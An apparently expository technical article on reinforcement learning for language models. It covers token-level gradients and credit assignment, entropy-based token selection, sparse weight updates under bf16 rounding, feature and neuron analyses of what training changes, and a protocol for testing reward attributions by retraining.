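A token with a probability of 0.01 gets a large gradient when it appears, but on average it contributes no more than a token with a probability of 0.99. The sum of $p(1-p)$ over all tokens at a position is 0.8 if five tokens are equally likely, and about 0.02 if one token has a probability of 0.99 and another has 0.01. Positions where the policy spreads probability across several tokens therefore produce most of the gradient.

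### Gradient size and responsibility for the score

A large gradient doesn't mean that a token affected the score. For a given prompt and preceding text, the expected gradient on the logit of token $v$ is

$$p_v(1-p_v)\,\big(\mathbb{E}[A \mid v] - \mathbb{E}[A \mid \text{not } v]\big)$$

The term in brackets is the difference between the average advantage when the policy chooses $v$ and the average when it chooses another token. The policy samples the token from its own probabilities, as in a randomised experiment, so this difference is the causal effect of the choice, including the effect of everything the policy writes afterwards.

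For example, a policy might first choose between a correct method, with probability 0.9, and a wrong one, then pick one of five equally likely connecting words that have no effect on the answer. Correct answers earn a reward of 1 and wrong ones 0, so a correct response has an advantage of 0.1. In that response, the gradient is 0.01 for the method token and 0.08 for the connecting word. The expected gradient, however, is 0.09 for the correct method and zero for the word.

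The gradient from one response therefore can't show which token was responsible for the reward. Averaging gradients over many responses that share the same text up to that token can, but a GRPO group rarely contains more than one such response.

### Should unlikely tokens count for less or more?

The gradient on the logits then passes back through the network. *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs* (Yang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) proves that at every layer the size of one token's gradient lies between two multiples of $1-p$, assuming that each layer can scale the gradient only within fixed limits. These limits multiply from layer to layer, so if each of 30 layers could scale the gradient by anything from 0.9 to 1.1, the upper bound would be several hundred times the lower one. The proof therefore doesn't guarantee that unlikely tokens have larger gradients than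 likely ones, but Yang and colleagues also measured the gradients of all the weights and found them roughly proportional to $1-p$.

They then tested how tokens affect each other, using a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and logic puzzles about knights who tell the truth and knaves who lie. Updating only the tokens with probability below 0.25 changed the probabilities of all tokens in nearly the same pattern as updating every token. After a normal update, slightly less than half of the tokens with a positive advantage and a probability above 0.75 became more likely, although their own gradients pushed their probabilities up. Every token's gradient changes the same model weights, so the larger gradients of unlikely tokens can outweigh those of likely ones. The test used plain gradient descent, so the relative influence of likely and unlikely tokens may differ under Adam.

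Yang and colleagues propose two remedies. The first multiplies each token's advantage by $\alpha p + 1 - \alpha$, which reduces the weight of unlikely tokens. With $\alpha$ at 0.3, the gradient of a token with a probability of 0.2 falls from 0.8 to 0.61, while that of a token with a probability of 0.99 stays at about 0.01. The second, Lopti, first updates the policy on tokens with probabilities up to 0.5, then on the rest.

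On the logic puzzles, a 3-billion-parameter model did 35.9% better with reweighting than with ordinary GRPO, and 38.5% better with Lopti. The gains in mathematics were much smaller. On one training set, the average score of Qwen2.5-7B rose from 39.0% to 40.0% with reweighting and to 39.6% with Lopti. On another, it rose from 39.8% to 41.1% with reweighting and to 40.7% with Lopti. Ignoring the likely tokens altogether made ordinary GRPO much worse on the puzzles.

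The Qwen Pilot Team advises the opposite, increasing the weight of unlikely tokens. To see which tokens mattered, the team had a base model write answers to AIME problems. At each position, they compared the chosen token's log-probability under the base model and under a version trained with reinforcement learning. If training had made the token much less likely, they replaced it with one sampled from the trained model. Replacing about 10% of tokens was enough to match the trained model's accuracy. Choosing positions by entropy, or by the divergence between the two models, required more replacements.

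*On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* reports that the tokens whose probability had risen most were still fairly unlikely in both models. The team therefore trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with DAPO, a variant of GRPO without the KL penalty, and prevented it from sampling its least likely tokens. Excluding only the tokens outside the top 95% of the probability at each position lowered accuracy substantially. The paper also reports that giving unlikely tokens more weight improved on DAPO.

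The sampling test doesn't show that large gradients on unlikely tokens caused the improvement. The filter removed those tokens from the responses themselves, so the policy also couldn't discover solutions that began with an unlikely step. The two research groups used different models, tasks and algorithms, so their results don't settle which weighting is better in general.

### Training only on high-entropy tokens

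Entropy measures how evenly the policy spreads probability over the possible next tokens at a position, regardless of which one is sampled. In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) measured it for over a million tokens that Qwen3-8B generated in answer to AIME problems. About half had an entropy below 0.01, and 20% were above 0.672. High-entropy tokens were often words that set the direction of the reasoning, such as "however", "suppose" and "because", while low-entropy tokens often completed a word or formula.

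Wang and colleagues trained models with DAPO on a set of mathematics problems, keeping the gradients of only the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy in each batch. The table compares these models' results on six mathematics benchmarks with those of models trained with ordinary DAPO.

| Model | Average, all tokens | Average, top 20% | Change on AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 53.7% | 54.2% | +0.8 points |
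| Qwen3-14B | 61.4% | 64.4% | +4.8 points |
| Qwen3-32B | 66.6% | 70.7% | +11.0 points |

Training on the other 80% of tokens led to much lower accuracy. For the two larger models, training on the top 10% of tokens by entropy was slightly worse than training on the top 20%. Wang and colleagues suggest that training on high-entropy tokens helps the policy keep exploring different solutions. The responses also became 24% to 61% longer on average, so some of the gain may come from more reasoning per problem.

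Part of the result follows from the gradient formula. At a position with entropy below 0.01, one token has a probability of at least 0.998, so it gets almost no gradient when the policy samples it. Discarding these tokens, which are half of the total, should therefore change little. The formula doesn't explain why the larger models improved, and the main comparisons don't include training on a random 20% of tokens. Wang and colleagues also saw a gain with Llama-3.1-8B, but they consider it less convincing because both versions scored poorly on AIME.

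Ignoring low-entropy tokens did no harm here, whereas ignoring likely tokens did harm on the logic puzzles. The tasks differ, and so do the two groups of tokens. Suppose one token has a probability of 0.6 and four others have 0.1 each. The entropy is about 1.23, so Wang and colleagues' rule would keep whichever token the policy picks, while a rule that drops tokens with probabilities above 0.5 would discard the most likely one. Conversely, a token with a probability of 0.01 at an otherwise certain position has a large gradient but low entropy.

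All the training experiments in this section use rewards from programs that check answers. A learned reward model might reward a polite tone or a longer answer, qualities that depend on many tokens throughout the response. Training on a few high-entropy tokens might then work less well.

### Writing an answer and deciding whether to keep it

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis*, divide a response by function instead of by probability. In their model, the policy writes an attempt at the answer, then decides whether to stop or try again. One network does both, but the log-probability of the response is a sum, so the gradient has one part for each function:

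$$\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) = \sum_{k=1}^{T} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_{\text{sample}}(\text{attempt}_k) + \sum_{k=1}^{T} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_d(\text{decision}_k)$$

Here $T$ is the number of attempts, $\pi_{\text{sample}}$ is the probability of writing an attempt, and $\pi_d$ is the probability of the decision that follows. Both probabilities depend on the text so far.

The theorem has two parts. First, the reward gives attempts and decisions the same advantage, apart from any discount for distance from the end. Zhao and colleagues call this *balanced gradient attribution*. Second, the KL penalty is unbalanced, because an attempt of $L$ tokens adds $L$ log-ratios between the policy and the reference model, while a decision adds one. If the typical log-ratio is the same size everywhere, an attempt's immediate penalty is about $L$ times as large as a decision's. Zhao and colleagues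 conclude that the penalty restricts changes in how the policy writes answers but leaves the policy relatively free to learn when to retry.

The theorem assumes a reward of 1 or 0 for the final answer, decisions that take one token each, no clipping, and a KL penalty that is part of the reward. "Balanced" describes only the advantage. The gradients can still be unbalanced, because an attempt has $L$ token gradients and a decision has one, and each token gradient also depends on $1-p$.

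The KL penalty on the decision to retry or stop isn't always small, because retrying leads to another attempt, whose penalty also counts against the choice to retry. In the paper's numerical example with three adjustable parameters, the KL gradient is 0.186 for writing answers, 0.079 for retrying after a wrong answer and 0.002 for stopping after a right one.

To test the hypothesis, Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to multiply four-digit by five-digit numbers. They compared GRPO with supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions that included mistakes and corrections. On 100 problems multiplying three-digit by six-digit numbers, the GRPO model got 90% right and the fine-tuned model 49%. On 100 problems multiplying three-digit by nine-digit numbers, the GRPO model got 34% right and the fine-tuned model 0%.

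They then estimated three probabilities from the outputs: that an attempt is right ($p_s$), that the policy keeps a right answer ($p_C$) and that it retries after a wrong one ($p_W$). If these stay constant over repeated attempts, the final accuracy is

$$\frac{p_s\,p_C}{1 - p_s(1-p_C) - (1-p_s)\,p_W}$$

For example, suppose a policy is right on 20% of attempts. If it keeps every right answer and retries after half of the wrong ones, its accuracy rises to 33%. On the harder problems, the GRPO model still retried after roughly 40% to 60% of wrong answers, while the fine-tuned model almost never did.

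This supports the claim that GRPO taught the model when to retry, but not the explanation based on the KL penalty. Zhao and colleagues didn't measure gradients in the trained model or train a version without the penalty. They also applied the penalty as a separate loss with a coefficient of only 0.001, although the theorem puts it in the reward. In a separate loss, the penalty on a later attempt doesn't count against the decision to retry. The formula's close fit to the observed accuracy is weak evidence too, because its three probabilities come from the same outputs as that accuracy.

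Their numerical example also shows a drawback of giving every token the same advantage. The policy gives a wrong answer, retries, gives the right answer and stops. The response has an advantage of 0.5, so training reinforces the wrong answer along with the retry and the right answer. The two answers contribute gradients of opposite sign to the parameter for correct answers, and the net gradient is −0.099. Training on this successful response therefore makes the policy slightly more likely to get its first attempt wrong.

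### Assigning credit to individual tokens

Finer methods give each token its own credit instead of the whole response's advantage. In the table, each step of that response counts as one token. The reward is 1, and the policy's expected reward at the start is 0.5.

| Step | Same advantage | Expected reward after the step | Value estimates | Redistributed reward | Selective traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
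| Wrong answer | 0.5 | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Retry | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 1.36 |
| Right answer | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.35 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Stop | 0.5 | – | 0.05 | 0 | 0.5 |

**Value estimates.** In PPO, the difference between the value function's successive predictions $V$ is the credit for the token between them:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t), \qquad A_t = \sum_{k\ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^k\,\delta_{t+k}$$

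Here $s_t$ is the text before token $t$, $r_t$ is any reward given at that token, and $\gamma$ is a discount for later rewards. The setting $\lambda$ determines how much credit a token also gets for later changes. The table uses $\lambda = 0$ and $\gamma = 1$. $\delta_t$ estimates how much a token changed the expected reward, given how the policy normally continues, but only if the predictions are accurate. Vine sampling avoids a learned value function by generating several continuations from points within the response and averaging their rewards, but the extra generation is cumbersome in large training runs.

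**Redistributing the reward.** A developer can instead divide the final score among the tokens or steps. In the table, the retry receives 0.4 of the point and the right answer 0.6. A developer who credits each token with only its own share assumes that the share captures the token's whole effect. Crediting each token with its own share plus all later ones keeps the expected policy gradient correct, as long as the shares add up to the score and each depends only on the text up to that token. Dividing the score according to the reward model's attention to each token violates the second condition if that attention depends on later text. Attention also doesn't measure how much a token changed the score.

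**Selective eligibility traces.** An *eligibility trace* is a running sum of the gradient directions of earlier tokens, which fades by a factor of $\gamma\lambda$ with each new token. Mou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Successor Eligibility Traces for RLVR*, use one to pass credit back from later tokens without a value function. Their method, S-trace, works as follows:

1. Give every token its ordinary GRPO gradient.
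2. Select the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy in each response.
3. At each later token, add the faded gradient directions of the selected earlier tokens, multiplied by the response's advantage and the later token's probability ratio.

A selected token can therefore still receive credit after clipping has removed its own gradient. In the table, only the retry is selected. With $\gamma\lambda$ at 0.9, its weight is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71, so its credit is 1.36. In a long response, the weight is close to 10 for selected tokens more than about 40 tokens from the end. Apart from clipping, S-trace therefore roughly multiplies the advantage of high-entropy tokens by ten. The method is based on the assumption that these tokens matter most, and it doesn't measure whether they changed the outcome.

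Mou and colleagues prove a bound on the difference between their gradient and that of a standard eligibility trace. The bound grows as the policy moves away from the version that generated the responses, and is also larger when the trace fades more slowly. The bound doesn't limit how far either gradient is from the true policy gradient.

On five mathematics benchmarks, S-trace improved average pass@16 over GRPO by 1.8 points for Qwen3-1.7B and 6.2 points for Qwen3-4B. Pass@16 is normally the share of problems that a model solves at least once in 16 tries. When Mou and colleagues selected tokens at random for Qwen3-4B, the average was 61.1%, compared with 64.7% for selection by entropy and about 58.5% for GRPO. So about two fifths of the gain didn't depend on choosing high-entropy tokens. With Qwen3-8B, S-trace averaged 49.2% on three harder benchmarks, compared with 46.6% for GRPO, but it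 did worse on AIME 2024 (58.6% against 69.6%).

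## Which weights and features of the policy change

At each training step, nearly every weight of the policy receives a gradient. Yet a comparison of the policy before and after reinforcement learning often finds that most weights have the same value as before. Both can be true, because "which weights change" can refer to four different measurements:

1. The gradient size is how steeply the training objective depends on a weight at one step.
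2. The accumulated update is the sum of all the steps that the optimiser takes on that weight.
3. The final weight change is the difference between the values in the saved models.
4. The effect on behaviour is how much the policy's responses change when someone reverses or copies the weight change.

### How steps cancel and rounding hides updates

Training software usually keeps a precise 32-bit copy of the weights but runs the network on a copy rounded to bfloat16 (bf16), a 16-bit format with two or three significant digits. The gap between neighbouring bf16 values grows with the size of the number, from about 4 millionths near 0.0005 to 122 millionths near 0.02.

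Suppose Adam moves each of four weights by 3 millionths per step for 40 steps. The last three columns are in millionths.

| Weight | Starting value | Steps | Total distance | Accumulated update | Final change in bf16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.02 | 40 up | 120 | 120 | 122 |
| B | 0.02 | 20 up, 20 down | 120 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0.02 | 25 up, 15 down | 120 | 30 | 0 |
| D | 0.0005 | 25 up, 15 down | 120 | 30 | 31 |

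Weight B's steps cancel out. C has moved, but by less than half the gap between adjacent bf16 values, so rounding hides the update. D has the same accumulated update as C, but it is visible because bf16 values are closer together near zero. The 32-bit copy keeps C's update, and 11 more upward steps would make it visible.

The table doesn't show gradient sizes because Adam's scaling largely removes them from the steps.

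The size of a weight's final change doesn't measure its effect on behaviour either. Weight A changed four times as much as weight D. But if A multiplies an input of 0.01 and D an input of 10, A's change alters the next internal value by about 1 millionth and D's by about 305 millionths, so A's change has about 1/250 of the effect.

### Evidence for small subnetworks

*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan et al., 2025) compares ten public models, trained with seven algorithms including PPO, GRPO and DPO, with the versions from which their training started. Between 68.5% and 96% of the weights were unchanged, compared with only 6% to 15% after supervised fine-tuning.

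Nearly every weight matrix had a similar share of changed weights, but the normalisation layers hardly changed. The updates also had nearly full rank, so unlike a LoRA update, they couldn't be reduced to a few directions per matrix.

Mukherjee and colleagues tracked the weights during training with PRIME, an algorithm that also rewards intermediate reasoning steps. About 20% of the weights were consistently updated and formed the final subnetwork. Another 8% received gradients that cancelled out. The remaining 70% or so appeared untouched throughout.

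Mukherjee and colleagues tested whether the subnetwork was sufficient by retraining the starting model with the gradients of all other weights set to zero. With PRIME, accuracy on a mathematics test was 72.2%, compared with 69.8% after full training. With DPO, the average over several tests was 41.9%, compared with 40.3%. The retrained weights matched those of the fully trained model in 90.5% of cases for PRIME and 94% for DPO, and in 100% for both when differences of up to 0.0001 were ignored. The 100% figure is hard to interpret without the same comparison for the starting model, because a loose enough tolerance makes any two versions look identical.

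The sparsity depended much more on the training text than on the KL penalty or gradient clipping. Removing both from a GRPO run barely affected it (68.8% of weights unchanged, compared with 69.8%). Supervised fine-tuning on a model's own correct answers left 91.2% of the weights unchanged, while DPO on text unlike the policy's own left only about 7% unchanged. Sparse updates therefore appear when a model trains on text to which it already assigns high probability, whether or not the training is reinforcement learning. The token-level gradients for such text tend to be small.

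### How the definition of a change affects the result

Weights that appear unchanged probably do receive gradients. In *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) trained five models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters with GRPO. At each step, about 99% of the weights had non-zero gradients, but about 99% also kept the same bf16 value. An update changes a weight's bf16 value only if it exceeds roughly 1/256 of the weight's size. At their learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶, a typical Adam step therefore changes the bf16 values only of weights smaller than about 0.0008 in magnitude. According to *SparseRL-Sync* (2026), which describes a system for sending updated weights between machines, the 32-bit update can change nearly every weight while the bf16 version shows almost no changes.

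The share of weights counted as unchanged also depends on the tolerance. Mukherjee and colleagues counted two values as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001, so a weight that doubled from 0.000001 to 0.000002 would count as unchanged. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, instead checked whether the bf16 value had changed at all. They found that 36% to 92% of weights stayed the same after reinforcement learning, compared with 0.6% to 18.8% after supervised fine-tuning. When they raised the learning rate, most of the sparsity disappeared, as expected if many updates had been too small to change the bf16 value.

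A stricter definition of a changed weight can leave no subnetwork. *What Broke & Why* counts a weight as changed only if it moves by more than 1% of the standard deviation of its matrix's original weights. No weight met this threshold in either a 14-billion-parameter model trained in full or a 32-billion-parameter model trained with LoRA.

| What counts as a change | Share of weights that changed | Source |
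|---|---|---|
| Non-zero gradient at one step | About 99% | Miahi and Belilovsky |
| New bf16 value after one step | About 1% | Miahi and Belilovsky |
| New bf16 value after the whole run | 8% to 64% | Zhu and colleagues |
| Difference above 0.00001 after the whole run | 4% to 32% | Mukherjee and colleagues |
| Difference above 1% of the matrix's standard deviation | 0% | *What Broke & Why* |

The models and training lengths differ between rows, so the figures aren't directly comparable. But the definition affects the answer at least as much as the choice of algorithm does.

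Reinforcement learning still changes fewer weights than supervised fine-tuning when both are measured with the same definition of an unchanged weight. *On the Geometry of On-Policy Distillation* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied Zhu and colleagues' bf16 test to Qwen3-8B. Supervised fine-tuning left 8.1% of the weights unchanged. Training the resulting model further with GRPO left 77.2% unchanged. Distillation, in which a stronger model guided each token of the policy's own responses, left 51.6% unchanged.

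### The three-gate account

Zhu and colleagues argue that sparsity is a symptom of a bias in where updates go. They explain this bias with three successive "gates".

The first gate limits the size of each update. In reinforcement learning, the policy trains on its own responses, so one step only shifts probability among things it already writes. If a step changes the output distribution by a KL divergence of at most $K$, and the curvature is at least $\mu$ in every direction of the update, the length of the update $\Delta$ is at most about

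$$\|\Delta\| \le \sqrt{2K/\mu}$$

PPO-style clipping has a similar effect even without a KL penalty.

The second gate is the geometry of the starting model. A weight matrix acts strongly on some input patterns and weakly on others. A *singular value* measures the strength for each pattern. Zhu and colleagues argue that a limited update tends to avoid the strongest, or principal, directions, where small changes would affect the outputs most. They also use a standard theorem to limit how far the update can rotate the top $k$ directions:

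$$\sin\theta \le \frac{\|\Delta W\|}{\sigma_k - \sigma_{k+1}}$$

Here $\Delta W$ is the change in the matrix and $\sigma_k$ is the matrix's $k$-th largest singular value. If the gap between the two singular values is 2 and the update has size 0.02, the rotation is at most about 0.6 degrees.

The third gate is rounding. It hides small updates, so a bias in where updates go looks like an absence of updates elsewhere.

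The measurements fit this account. In one representative layer, Shen and colleagues found rotations below 0.5 degrees after reinforcement learning and above 10 degrees after supervised fine-tuning. Zhu and colleagues studied principal weights, which are the largest entries in a simplified version of each matrix built from its strongest directions. They found that reinforcement learning changed these weights less often than chance would predict. Training only the principal weights gave the slowest progress of the options they tested. Training only the non-principal and low-magnitude weights, together about 70% of the total, closely tracked ordinary training.

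However, the theory is weaker on the second gate than on the other two. The rotation bound applies to any small update, so a small rotation doesn't show that the geometry steered the update. Rounding could also explain much of why updates appear to avoid principal weights, because these weights tend to be large and large weights need larger updates before they visibly change. In Shen and colleagues' GRPO run, 73% of the visible changes were in the smallest 30% of weights. Zhu and colleagues reply that rounding can't be the whole explanation, because the optimiser works in 32 bits. A steady push on a large weight would eventually become visible, as it did for weight A.

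#### The rotation test

To test whether geometry determines where updates go, Zhu and colleagues rewrote parts of Qwen3-4B-Base without changing what the model computes. In layers 20 and 25, they rotated the values produced by one attention matrix and cancelled the effect with a matching rotation of the next matrix, which takes those values as input. They also reordered the attention heads in layer 20. They then trained the rewritten model and compared the positions of its changed weights with those from an ordinary run.

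The overlap fell to chance level in the rewritten layers but stayed high in all the others, as it did between two ordinary runs. Zhu and colleagues interpret this as strong causal evidence that the starting model's geometry determines where updates go.

The test shows that which weights change depends on how the starting model arranges them. But it doesn't separate the effects of geometry and rounding, because rotation also changes the size of individual weights. Rotating the pair (0.02, 0.0005) by 45 degrees gives about (0.0138, 0.0145), so the pair no longer contains a tiny weight in which small updates would easily show. Some loss of overlap was also likely because a given position no longer holds the same quantity. If two heads swap places, for example, training could change the same head and still appear to change different weights.

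Training two models with the same reward can change different weights in each, even if the models behaved identically beforehand. The position of a changed weight therefore has meaning only relative to how that particular network represents its computation, which limits what a list of changed weights can show.

### Does location reflect the reward or the starting model?

Zhu and colleagues compared five models trained from the same starting model with different data and variants of reinforcement learning. For each pair of models, they computed the Jaccard overlap (the number of weights changed in both, divided by the number changed in either). In the 13th block, the overlap averaged about 0.58, compared with about 0.43 for random sets of the same size. The changed weights formed stripes along certain rows and columns, and in a separate run the same stripes became denser as training continued.

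The size of the starting weights could produce an overlap like this. Suppose half the weights are small and have a 90% chance of changing visibly, while the other half are large and have a 30% chance. In two runs that are otherwise independent, 45% of all weights change in both and 75% change in at least one, so the overlap is 0.60. A calculation that assumes all weights are equally likely to change would predict an overlap of 0.43 by chance. The two runs would therefore appear to change the same subnetwork even if their rewards had nothing in common.

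Mukherjee and colleagues' experiments with DPO also suggest that the training signal has limited influence on which weights change. When they changed only the random seed, about 61% of the weights that changed in one run also changed in the other. When they changed the training data instead, 67% of the weights in the smaller set of changed weights were also in the larger set. The overlap expected by chance was 37% in both cases. Changing the data therefore reduced the overlap no more than changing the seed did.

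*PRISM* (2026) compared reinforcement learning with and without an earlier stage of additional pretraining. For each type of matrix, the share of weights that changed differed by at most 1.8 percentage points between the two. These shares may therefore depend on the model's architecture or original pretraining, although similar shares don't mean that the same weights changed.

#### A bound that separates the reward from the model

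Zhang, Mukherjee and Peng (2026), in *Understanding LLM Parameter Update Sparsity through the Lens of Fisher*, explain why different rewards might produce large gradients in the same places. For weight $i$, they measure how sensitive the policy's probabilities are to that weight:

$$F_i = \mathbb{E}\big[(\partial_i \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x))^2\big]$$

This quantity, the diagonal *Fisher information*, depends on the policy and the prompts but not on the reward. The earlier limit on how much pressure a reward can exert also holds for each weight's gradient $g_i$:

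$$|g_i| \le \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_x \text{Var}(r\mid x)}\;\sqrt{F_i}$$

Only the second factor varies between weights, and it doesn't depend on the reward. If the first factor is 0.5, a weight with $F_i = 0.01$ can have a gradient of at most 0.05, and a weight with $F_i = 0.0001$ at most 0.005, regardless of what the reward measures.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-1.7B-Base with mathematics problems. Before training, the 1% of weights with the highest Fisher values included 47% of the weights whose gradients were in the largest 1%, compared with the 1% expected from a random selection. Sampling error could account for part of this overlap, because it also tends to be larger in the gradients of weights with high Fisher values.

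A second test avoids this problem. The researchers chose the most sensitive weights before training and froze the rest. Training 0.1% of the weights achieved 85% of the improvement from full training, and training 5% achieved 99%. Training random sets of the same size achieved substantially less.

These results seem to contradict Zhu and colleagues' claim that reinforcement learning favours directions where the outputs are less sensitive, but the two studies measured different things. Zhang and colleagues ranked gradients, while Zhu and colleagues looked at which weights had changed in bf16 by the end of training. Adam reduces the advantage of weights with large gradients, and rounding makes changes to small weights easier to see. Zhu and colleagues also used principal weights as a proxy for curvature because measuring curvature was impractical. Both sets of training results may hold, since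 a policy can learn the same task through different subsets of weights. Showing that one subset is sufficient doesn't prove that ordinary training relies on it.

Which weights change therefore appears to depend more on the starting model than on the reward, at least in these experiments. The values of the changes do depend on the reward. For example, a reward for long answers and an equal penalty for them have exactly opposite gradients, so both would have their largest gradients in the same weights, but one would make the policy's answers longer and the other shorter. A map of where the weights changed wouldn't distinguish them, but the signs of the changes could.

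#### Evidence from learned reward models

Most of this evidence comes from training with rewards that a program checks. Zhu and colleagues examined two versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct trained on preferences, one with DPO and the other with SimPO, a similar method without a reference model. Both had small rotations and few changes to principal weights. Mukherjee and colleagues also found sparse changes, with 81.4% of weights unchanged in an 8-billion-parameter DPO model and 95.2% in a 70-billion-parameter one.

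DPO and SimPO train directly on preference pairs, and the PPO and GRPO models in Mukherjee and colleagues' comparison are mathematics and reasoning models, so neither group shows what happens when a policy is trained on a reward model learned from human preferences. The Fisher bound also applies to such a reward, but the overlap between runs might differ. A direct test would train policies from one starting model on several reward models, then compare the weights that change in each policy with those that change in runs differing only in the random seed.

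### Tracking features during training

Features may be easier to interpret than individual weights. A sparse autoencoder can split the policy's internal state into features, but separately trained autoencoders number their features differently, so feature 20 in one has no relation to feature 20 in another. To avoid this, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, trained one autoencoder per layer on internal states from all stages of training and then kept it fixed. Their main analysis has four steps:

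1. Train Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics problems with GRPO and save 13 versions between steps 0 and 600.
2. Collect internal states from all 13 versions and train one autoencoder with 12,288 features on them.
3. Run every version through this autoencoder and record the average activity of each feature.
4. Subtract each feature's activity at step 0 from its activity at the end.

Only about ten features changed substantially. The largest change in the second-last layer was more than four times the largest in layer 6. Features that became more active responded mainly to arithmetic operators, paragraph breaks, mathematical formatting and the start of a new step. Those that became less active responded to objects and units in the problem and to connecting text.

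Du and colleagues also looked for features whose activity followed the reward. Most of those that rose with it again marked formatting and steps. One feature for paragraph breaks had a rank correlation of 0.93 with the reward during training.

A correlation like this is weak evidence of a cause. The reward generally rose during training, and any two quantities that rise at every checkpoint have a rank correlation of 1, even if they are unrelated. The feature might raise the reward, or another change, such as writing out more steps, might raise both. The reward in this study required the final answer to appear inside special tags or a box, so we would expect some formatting features to rise even if the policy's reasoning stayed the same.

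Du and colleagues measured the features' average activity at the last token of the prompt, before the policy had written anything, but interpreted the features from tokens it wrote later. The autoencoder reproduced less than half of the variance in the internal states, and no feature would show changes in the rest.

#### Steering the starting model

To test for a causal effect, Du and colleagues added the directions of the strengthened features to the starting model's internal state, without changing its weights. They scored the responses on strict accuracy, which counts only correct answers in the required format, and lenient accuracy, which ignores the format.

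| Model | Strict accuracy | Lenient accuracy | Answers in the required format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 5.0% | 27.5% | 9.2% |
| Steering strength 5 | 7.5% | 25.0% | 31.7% |
| Steering strength 10 | 19.2% | 33.3% | 60.0% |
| Steering strength 15 | 11.7% | 20.0% | 46.7% |
| Steering strength 20 | 0.0% | 0.8% | 3.3% |
| After reinforcement learning | 17.5% | 30.8% | 53.3% |

Steering at a strength of 10 reproduced the improvement in strict accuracy from reinforcement learning. Random directions did not produce the same peak, so the effect wasn't simply due to disturbing the network. But most of the effect was on the format. The confidence intervals for lenient accuracy overlap widely for the starting model, the model steered at strength 10 and the trained model, so this test doesn't clearly show that either method improved the underlying mathematics. Du and colleagues say steering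 recovers around 80% of the gain from reinforcement learning, although the strict accuracies in the table give slightly more than 100%.

The choice of measure can reverse the conclusion. In an earlier analysis, Du and colleagues measured only lenient accuracy, steered more strongly, and concluded that these features were ineffective or harmful. They now consider that analysis superseded.

Much of what the policy learned for GSM8K was already available from the starting model with a suitable prompt. Adding a few worked examples to the prompt raised the starting model's accuracy from 39.6% to 74.8%, close to the 76.0% that the trained model achieved without examples. On a harder test, the examples provided only about a third of the gain from training.

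#### Features that are necessary but not sufficient

Du and colleagues also identified a set of features linked to arithmetic. Removing these features from the trained model lowered lenient accuracy on GSM8K from 35.8% to 24.2%. Removing random sets of the same size or a set of formatting features had almost no effect. The formatting comparison is less informative than the random one because lenient accuracy ignores formatting.

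The best attempt at adding the arithmetic features to the starting model held them at a fixed level of activity and raised accuracy by 6 percentage points, compared with about 34 from reinforcement learning. These features stayed active while the trained model wrote, but gradually faded in the starting model. A fixed addition may not reproduce a computation that has to respond to each new token.

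Longer training also improved more than the format. After 2,000 further steps at a constant learning rate, lenient accuracy rose from 30.0% to 40.8%. About 86% of the total increase in feature activity had occurred in the first 50 steps of the original run, so the features that change most and earliest may not be the ones that cause later gains in reasoning. The causal results come from the 1.5-billion-parameter model. Du and colleagues found similar formatting features in models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, but the tests in which they removed features were inconclusive.

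### Neurons in preference training

Studies of DPO and toxic language look at individual neurons. Lee and colleagues (2024) concluded that DPO makes a model less toxic mainly by reducing the activity of "toxic neurons", whose outputs point towards toxic words. They traced this reduction to weight changes in earlier layers.

*How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024) tested the claim in several models. For each model, the researchers trained a probe to recognise toxicity and selected the 256 MLP neurons whose output directions were most similar to the probe's direction. They then ran the original model with these neurons' activity set to its level after DPO, leaving everything else unchanged. If the neurons were responsible for most of DPO's effect, this should have reduced toxicity almost as much as DPO did.

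Changes to the selected neurons reproduced only 2.5% to 24% of the reduction in toxicity, depending on the model. These neurons made up less than 0.05% of all MLP neurons, so their share of the effect was at least 50 times their share of the neurons. The rest of the reduction depended on changes elsewhere, including in neurons that a search for toxic directions would miss.

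## Testing an attribution by intervention

The experiment on toxic neurons tested an attribution to part of a finished policy. To test an attribution to part of a reward, a researcher has to change the reward and train the policy again. If that part caused a behaviour, a policy trained without it should show less of the behaviour.

### The test in five steps

Suppose a researcher concludes that one feature of a reward model made a policy write more bulleted lists. The full test works as follows:

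1. State the prediction before training. For example, without the feature, fewer than 20% of responses will contain a list, compared with 40% under the original reward.
2. Score matched responses with and without a list, first with the original reward model and then with the feature removed. If removing it doesn't shrink the score gap, the feature doesn't reward lists and there is no need to train a policy.
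3. Prepare two edited rewards, one without the feature and one without a random feature that affects the scores by a similar amount. Rescale both so that scores vary as much within each prompt as they did originally.
4. Train policies from the same starting model with the original reward and both edited ones, using several random seeds for each.
5. Measure how often the new policies write lists, how good their answers are, and how often they use likely substitutes such as headings or bold text.

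The rescaling in the third step matters because of the KL penalty. Halving every score has the same effect on the best policy as doubling $\beta$. If an edit shrinks the scores, the policy stays closer to the reference model and may show less of every rewarded behaviour, including lists.

The table gives four possible results, assuming that the starting model uses lists in 10% of its responses.

| Original reward | Feature removed | Random feature removed | Conclusion |
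|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 14% | 39% | The policy needed the feature for most of the increase |
| 40% | 39% | 40% | The policy didn't need the feature |
| 40% | 22% | 23% | Either edit weakens the reward, so the result says nothing specific about the feature |
| 40% | 14%, but headings triple | 39% | The feature caused the lists, and the policy now uses another format |

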